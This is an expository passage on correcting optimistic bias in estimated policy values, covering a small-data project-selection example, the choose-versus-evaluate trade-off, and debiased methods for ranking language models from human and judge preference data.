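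*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) studies problems with many uncertain quantities and little data on each. In one example, a decision maker can accept or reject each of 100 projects, of which 14 are worth 1 and the rest are worth −1. The decision maker has three noisy measurements of each project's value, with a variance of 2, and accepts every project whose average measurement is positive. The average results over simulated datasets are as follows:

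| Estimate of the accepted projects' total value | Average |
|---|---|
| Sum of their measured averages | 18.36 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | −1.86 |
| Corrected estimate | 2.95 |
| True value | 2.97 |

Cross-validation is wrong by almost 5 because it evaluates a different policy. It chooses projects using two measurements and checks them against the third. With so little data, using two measurements instead of three lowers the policy's true value from 2.97 to −1.87.

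The corrected estimate works out how much of the apparent value comes from noise. A project's noise causes optimism only if it can affect the decision, so the bias depends on how many estimates lie close to zero. To measure this, the method adds a little extra noise to one project's estimate, solves the decision problem again and records how much the apparent total value rises. Let $V(\hat v)$ be the highest apparent total value, $\sigma_j$ the standard error for project $j$, and $h$ a small number. The estimated overstatement from that project is

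$$\frac{\sigma_j}{h}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat v + \text{noise}_j) - V(\hat v)\big], \qquad \text{noise}_j \sim N(0,\; h^2 + 2h\sigma_j).$$

The sum over projects is subtracted from the apparent total. A small $h$ reduces bias but makes the correction more variable.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the relative error shrinks as the number of decisions grows, even if the amount of data on each stays fixed, as long as the decisions are only loosely linked. They assume that the total value is linear in the decisions and that the estimates are unbiased and approximately normal, with known precision. The method can also compare policies, and it did so better than cross-validation in a case study of emergency response to cardiac arrests in Ontario. Like inference on winners, it corrects for noise but not for a misspecified model.

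### A right choice with a wrong value

Data that lead to a good choice of policy can still give a poor estimate of that policy's value. Suppose two treatments have true values of 2 and 1, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the treatment with the higher estimate picks the better one 76% of the time. The chosen treatment's estimate averages 2.20, but its true value averages 1.76. Choosing on half the data and evaluating on the other half gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen treatment's value, but it picks the better treatment only 69% of the time and raises expected regret from 0.24 to 0.31.

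Berman and colleagues therefore recommend different methods for different goals. In their simulations, the plug-in choice had the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed. The best method for estimating the chosen treatment's value depended on the size of the difference. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were equally good or differed by only 0.2 standard deviations of individual outcomes. At 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate was best because the better treatment was nearly always chosen.

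An inflated value can still cause a bad decision if it determines whether to adopt the winner. In the example above, suppose that switching from the existing treatment is worthwhile only if the winner's value exceeds 2. The average winning estimate of 2.20 is above this threshold, but the average true value of 1.76 is not. Correcting the estimate helps here, but it can also add variance. Berman and colleagues note that a company testing new designs against a well-tested default may then no longer be able to tell whether the winner is an improvement.

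### Comparing language models

Leaderboards rank language models by people's preferences between their answers, and developers use the scores both to choose a model and to report how good it is. Predictions from a fitted preference model, or from another language model acting as judge, can fill in comparisons that nobody made. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) correct the resulting scores with a doubly robust method called DMLRank.

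Let $g_{jk}(x)$ be the probability that people prefer model $j$'s answer to model $k$'s on prompt $x$. The target is the average over prompts of some known function $F$ of these probabilities. One choice of $F$ gives each model's average win rate against the others, and another gives scores like those of the Bradley-Terry model. The plug-in estimate averages $F(\hat g(x_i))$. DMLRank adds a correction for every pair with a human label:

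$$\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[F(\hat g(x_i)) + \sum_{j\ne k}\frac{s_{i,jk}}{\hat\mu_{jk}(x_i)}\,F'_{jk}\,\big(z_{i,jk}-\hat g_{jk}(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $s_{i,jk}$ is 1 if someone compared the two models on that prompt and 0 otherwise, $\hat\mu_{jk}$ is the probability of such a comparison, and $z_{i,jk}$ is the label. The derivative $F'_{jk}$ measures how strongly the score depends on that pair. The predictions $\hat g$ come from cross-fitting.

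For example, suppose model A beats B 60% of the time and C 50% of the time, so its average win rate is 55%. The preference model predicts 80% and 50%, which average 65%. If people compare A with B on a tenth of the prompts, each label has a weight of 10 and the derivative is ½. The correction averages $0.1 \times 10 \times \tfrac12 \times (0.6-0.8) = -0.1$, which brings the estimate back to 55%.

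These weights depend on how often people compared two models, not on how probable a particular answer was, so unlike DRPO's weights, they don't grow with answer length. DMLRank needs answers from each model it ranks, and it can still become unstable if people rarely compare some pairs.

Frauen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known scores. The table shows the results with 1,000 prompts for intervals that should contain the truth 95% of the time. Rank centrality is a score based on a random walk that tends to move from each model to those that beat it.

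| Score | Plug-in error | Debiased error | Plug-in intervals containing the truth | Debiased intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 0.38 | 0.15 | 17% | 94% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.62 | 0.25 | 9% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | 0.52 | 0.27 | 12% | 91% |

With 3,000 prompts, the error in the average win rate fell to 0.10 for the plug-in estimate and 0.05 for the debiased estimate. But the plug-in intervals still contained the true value only 15% of the time, so they understated the uncertainty.

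Frauen and colleagues also ranked 20 models using 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers. Plug-in and debiased scores were similar, and the rankings mostly agreed with a published one. The main difference was that the plug-in intervals had almost no width. Nobody knows the true scores, so this test cannot show which estimates were more accurate. The method assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a pair gets a label is unrelated to what the label would be. If users vote mainly when they see a clear winner, the scores may be biased.

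*Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) compares two models within a topic, such as anatomy. It estimates the average difference between the models' rewards over all prompts, counting the difference as zero for prompts outside the topic. It assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds for each prompt, which makes it possible to learn about two models that nobody compared directly.

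Suppose people compared A with B and B with C, and the fitted model predicts that both pairs are evenly matched. But A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time. Dividing the residuals, 0.05 and 0.02, by $P(1-P) = 0.25$ gives corrections of 0.20 and 0.08 to the two reward gaps, so the estimated gap between A and C rises by 0.28. With more models, many chains of comparisons connect A to C. The method averages over these chains with a random walk that favours more informative comparisons, and the estimate has the lowest variance achievable in large samples.

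In 100 simulated datasets per setting, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. When rewards were a linear function of a single feature, the debiased estimate was no more accurate than the plug-in estimate. With 50 features and a non-linear reward, the two estimates had similar bias, but the debiased estimate varied much less.

Zhang and colleagues then compared five older language models on medical and biological questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4o was significantly better than the others on all five topics, while GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 differed significantly only on college medicine. Fewer differences were significant when only half of the model pairs were used. Each topic had only 100 questions, and the judge compared each pair of models 100 times on every question. The theory treats these repeated comparisons as independent prompts, so the intervals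 may be too narrow for conclusions about new questions. The estimates would also reflect any preference GPT-4 has for answers like its own.
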